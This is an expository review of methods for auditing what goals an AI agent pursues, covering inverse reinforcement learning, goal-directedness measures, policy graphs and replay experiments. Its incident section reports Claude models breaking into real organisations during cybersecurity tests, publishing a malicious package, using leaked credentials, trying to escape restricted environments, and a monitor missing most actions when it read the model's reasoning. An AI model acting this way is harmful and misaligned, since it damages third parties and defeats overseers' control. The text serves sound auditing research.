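Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. For a language model, the behaviour is the text it writes, and researchers usually compare the model's answers before and after reward training.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small models that they had trained to avoid toxic language. They paired an answer o⁺ from the trained model with an answer o⁻ from the original model to the same prompt, and fitted a reward

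R(o) = w · h(o) + b

where h(o) is the original model's internal representation of the text. If x = R(o⁺) − R(o⁻), the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so ranking a pair the wrong way round costs more.

The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or harmless with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the reward that had trained the models. This result calls for caution, because a reward that outperforms the training reward on human labels can't be an exact copy of it. The pairs also contrasted harmless text from the trained model with toxic text from the original model, so almost any method would learn to detect toxicity from them, whatever other objectives the trained model had.

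Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, ran a more demanding test. They assume that reward training changes the probability of each answer like this:

π_trained = π_original × exp(R/β) / Z

Here β controls how close the trained model stays to the original, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

R = β log(π_trained / π_original) + a constant for each prompt

If training doubles the probability of one answer and leaves another's unchanged, the first answer's reward must be higher by β log 2. In practice, the researchers give a network five answers to a prompt, one from the trained model and four from the original, and train it to identify the trained model's answer. The network's score for each answer is the recovered reward.

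They tested this on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When they trained fresh copies of the original model on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred the copies' answers to those of the audited model 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

This is good evidence that the recovered reward can reproduce the behaviour. But direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one set of answers over another without building a separate reward, reproduced it slightly better, so copying behaviour doesn't require identifying an objective. The formula also turns any change between the two models into reward, including a change of tone. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards could produce the same policy. They also need about 100 to 500 labelled examples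 of cheating to find the parts of the reward that encourage it, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for won't have those examples.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of recovering a single one. They update it in rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. If the distribution narrows, they conclude that the ambiguity is shrinking. If it widens, the evidence may be contradictory or the assumed form of the reward may be wrong. Training a model on the average of the final distribution reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

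However, the method treats the weights on different features as independent, which can make the distribution look too narrow. Suppose one feature marks the coin and another marks the end wall, and the two always appear together. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but not the difference. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data measure the sum with a variance of 1/99, each weight's true variance falls only to about 0.5, but the independent approximation gives 0.01. An auditor would see the distribution narrow sharply even though the data could not distinguish between the coin and the wall as the agent's objective.

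A recovered reward is also more useful if people can read it. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write candidate reward functions as computer code, and improves them through evolutionary search. An auditor could see whether the code refers to the coin or the right-hand edge. But if both versions fit the recorded runs equally well, the runs provide no evidence for choosing between them.

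### Measuring goal-directedness

Inverse reinforcement learning will return some reward even for an agent that has no goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much it helps to assume that an agent has one. Their measure is maximum-entropy goal-directedness, and they calculate it as follows:

1. Choose a candidate goal and express it as a utility function, which scores outcomes.
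2. Work out how agents of every level of competence would pursue it. Each of these model agents chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) reflects the utility to expect after that action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches the best action.
3. Find the β that best predicts the real agent's actions.
4. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

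For an agent with k possible actions, the result is

max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a) − log(1/k))]

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69. One that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

If the auditor has no candidate goal, a neural network can search for the utility function with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of the test on an agent that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, both scores fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target area, the score for the true reward fell because more policies would succeed by accident. The score from the search stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest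 target squares, and the search found the goal of reaching only those squares, which was narrower than the goal in the agent's reward function.

The result depends heavily on which outcomes the auditor considers. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be pointless. An agent that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. If an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as highly for the step as for the outcome, so the measure can't show which one the agent values for its own sake.

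The measure also covers only situations where the auditor observed the agent. In the original CoinRun levels, it would not distinguish the goal of collecting the coin from the goal of reaching the coin's usual position.

### Policy graphs

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, need only a record of an agent's actions and surroundings:

1. Describe each situation in terms that a person can read, such as "holding soup".
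2. Count how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and which situation follows.
3. Guess a desire, defined as taking a certain action in certain situations, such as delivering soup at the counter.
4. For every situation, add up the probabilities of all the paths by which the agent would go on to fulfil the desire. If the total exceeds a threshold, attribute that intention to the agent.

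This was tested with a threshold of 0.5 on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup together. In one kitchen, a trained agent had an attributable intention 77 per cent of the time and fulfilled those intentions with 91 per cent probability. In another, agents that specialised in serving had an attributable intention only about 15 per cent of the time. An agent that moved at random also tended to fulfil its attributed intentions, because it sometimes stood where almost any sequence of moves would succeed. But in the second kitchen it was in such a position less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so an auditor has to check both how often an agent has an attributable intention and how often it fulfils one.

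People have to guess the agent's desires, although the graph can help by identifying long stretches of behaviour that none of the guesses explains. In one such stretch, from step 200 to step 280 of a run, the agent was waiting for a plate that the other agent had not passed. A more serious problem is that the calculation measures what the agent is likely to bring about, which may differ from what it is trying to bring about. For the original CoinRun agent, the calculation would yield high confidence that the agent intends to collect the coin. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also note that policy graphs can't be used to answer counterfactual questions, since they contain only observed behaviour.

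### A test in six steps

None of these methods can separate goals that lead to the same actions, so an auditor has to create a situation in which the actions differ. For the CoinRun agent, a full test could go like this:

1. Name the rival goals, such as collecting the coin, reaching the end wall and moving right.
2. Work out where they predict different actions. A coin behind the agent separates the first goal from the other two, and a wall that the agent can pass through separates those two from each other.
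3. Before running anything, write down how probable each result would be under each goal.
4. Change the environment or the model accordingly, and record what the agent does.
5. Check the surviving goal in new situations that played no part in choosing it.
6. Give one group of auditors local explanations as well as the behaviour, give another group only the behaviour, and compare their predictions.

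Researchers have carried out most of these steps, but seldom together. Langosco and colleagues named rival goals and changed the environment by moving the coin and by making the wall permeable. Mini and colleagues also changed the model by editing the channels that tracked the cheese. Brown and Young checked their fitted preferences on pairs of objects they had not used for fitting.

Researchers seem to write down probabilities in advance less often. Without them, an auditor can reconcile almost any result with a favourite goal. If the agent runs past the coin, the auditor can say that its goal was still the coin but it failed to recognise it. Atrey and colleagues' standard form for claims about saliency maps would help, because it requires researchers to state the behaviour they expect, though not how likely that behaviour would be under a rival explanation.

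Existing studies have made only part of the comparison in step 6. The study of counterfactual images for Pacman had a control group without images, and AI investigators have searched for planted objectives with and without interpretability tools. Both times, the researchers scored the answers against goals they had trained into the agents. A more informative study would let two groups of auditors change the environment, give local explanations to only one group, and score both groups' predictions about an agent that learned an unplanned goal, as in CoinRun.

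What the auditors are asked also matters. Gyevnar and Towers point out that predictions of an agent's next action are easy to score, but the action can also be easy to guess. Asking which change to the situation would alter the agent's decision is closer to step 2, but it wouldn't be a fair test of counterfactual explanations because they often contain the answer.

### How much is each piece of evidence worth?

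Suppose the three CoinRun goals are equally likely at first. The auditor explains one jump, and the coin is highlighted. The probability of this is 0.6 if the agent is seeking the coin and 0.5 under each of the other goals. Since the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out, and the probability that the agent is seeking the coin becomes

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.375

compared with 0.333 before. Now suppose that the auditor instead puts the coin behind the agent, and the agent turns back. If the probabilities of this are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is

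0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82

These likelihoods are only illustrative. With them, about 12 independent saliency maps would provide as much evidence as one change to the environment, and maps of similar frames from the same network are far from independent. If an auditor had already moved the coin, adding the evidence from the map would raise the probability only from 0.82 to 0.84.

The calculation doesn't account for explanations suggesting goals the auditor hadn't considered, which may be their best use. If the true goal isn't on the auditor's list, no result can raise its probability above zero. Attributions prompted the right suspicions about the padded aeroplane photographs and about Michaud and colleagues' reward model, and experiments then confirmed them. Auditors in step 6 should therefore be free to use explanations to think of goals and choose experiments, and the comparison should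 count how many experiments each group needs.

### Judging motive after an incident

An auditor sometimes has to start with something a model has already done. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's live database.

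When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic revised this view and concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their stated beliefs.

The September assessment used the models' written reasoning, their answers to follow-up questions, readings of their activations, and replays. In a replay, the researchers edited the record of the run, restarted the model from the edited point, and checked whether it acted differently. Replays are close to step 4 of the test.

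| Model | Added to the record | Replays in which the model still acted against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that it was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a real business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
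| Opus 4.7 | An instruction prohibiting access | 0% |

If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about its surroundings, signs that the system was real should have made it more cautious. With such signs, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was a real company, and evidence about permission changed its actions. The two intrusions were similar but had different explanations, which the researchers could separate only by changing one piece of evidence at a time.

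Activation readings added much less. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 actions. At 44 of these, a natural language autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence.

### A single lapse or a standing tendency?

One run can be misleading even when the model does the right thing. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

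Replays have their own bias because they begin in the middle of a run that has already gone wrong. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, and in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that the model tended to continue whatever it was already doing.

Anthropic therefore also ran models from the beginning in simulated scenarios. In a task that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 also tried to escape its restricted environment in 59 per cent of runs on coding tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. These results are good evidence of a standing tendency, but the exact rates are less reliable because an automated tester was trying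 to provoke harmful behaviour. In every severely harmful run, the model also wrote, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

The objective behind the tendency, if there was one, is harder to identify. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. But an agent trying to complete the task and one trying to do whatever training rewarded would usually act the same way. In a replay experiment, the researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it always did so within four turns of losing its target. This is evidence against a goal of finding the secret no matter what. But the offer both gave permission to stop and removed the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Giving permission while keeping a penalty would help separate the two.

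The assessment also includes a test similar to step 6, in which the explanation is the model's own reasoning. An AI monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it read the model's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when it did not. The rate was lower with the reasoning because it led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. For the research model, the reasoning helped, and the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it caused. Reasoning is not an attribution, but an auditor who has an explanation can evidently do worse than one who sees only behaviour.

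### What if there is no stable goal?

A test that only compares goals assumes that the agent has one. Some agents may just have a collection of habits, and the test would then pick whichever goal happened to fit best. To avoid this, the auditor can add a fourth possibility to the CoinRun calculation: an agent with no stable goal, which turns back half of the time. If all four possibilities start out equally likely and the agent turns back once, the probability that it is seeking the coin is

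0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.56

instead of 0.82. Repeating the test can settle the matter. If the agent turns back in nine out of ten independent trials, the probability that it is seeking the coin rises to about 98 per cent. If it turns back in five, the probability that it has no stable goal is also about 98 per cent.

An even split could still come from an agent whose goal depends on the circumstances. The maze agent sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, but three distances usually predicted its choice. The auditor should look for such patterns before concluding that an agent has no goal.

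Behavioural methods can also give a negative answer. A goal-directedness score near zero is one example, although MacDermott and colleagues warn that the auditor may just have measured the wrong outcomes. Brown and Young's object scores depend less on having a good list of goals. If no set of scores had predicted their agents' new choices better than chance, that would have been evidence against stable preferences among those objects.

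Mythos 5's response to the reminders seems to reflect a tendency to carry on with its current plan. It doesn't fit a firm commitment to staying within the task's scope or a firm goal of going beyond it. To predict what such a model will do next, an auditor may need to know how recently someone told it to stop.
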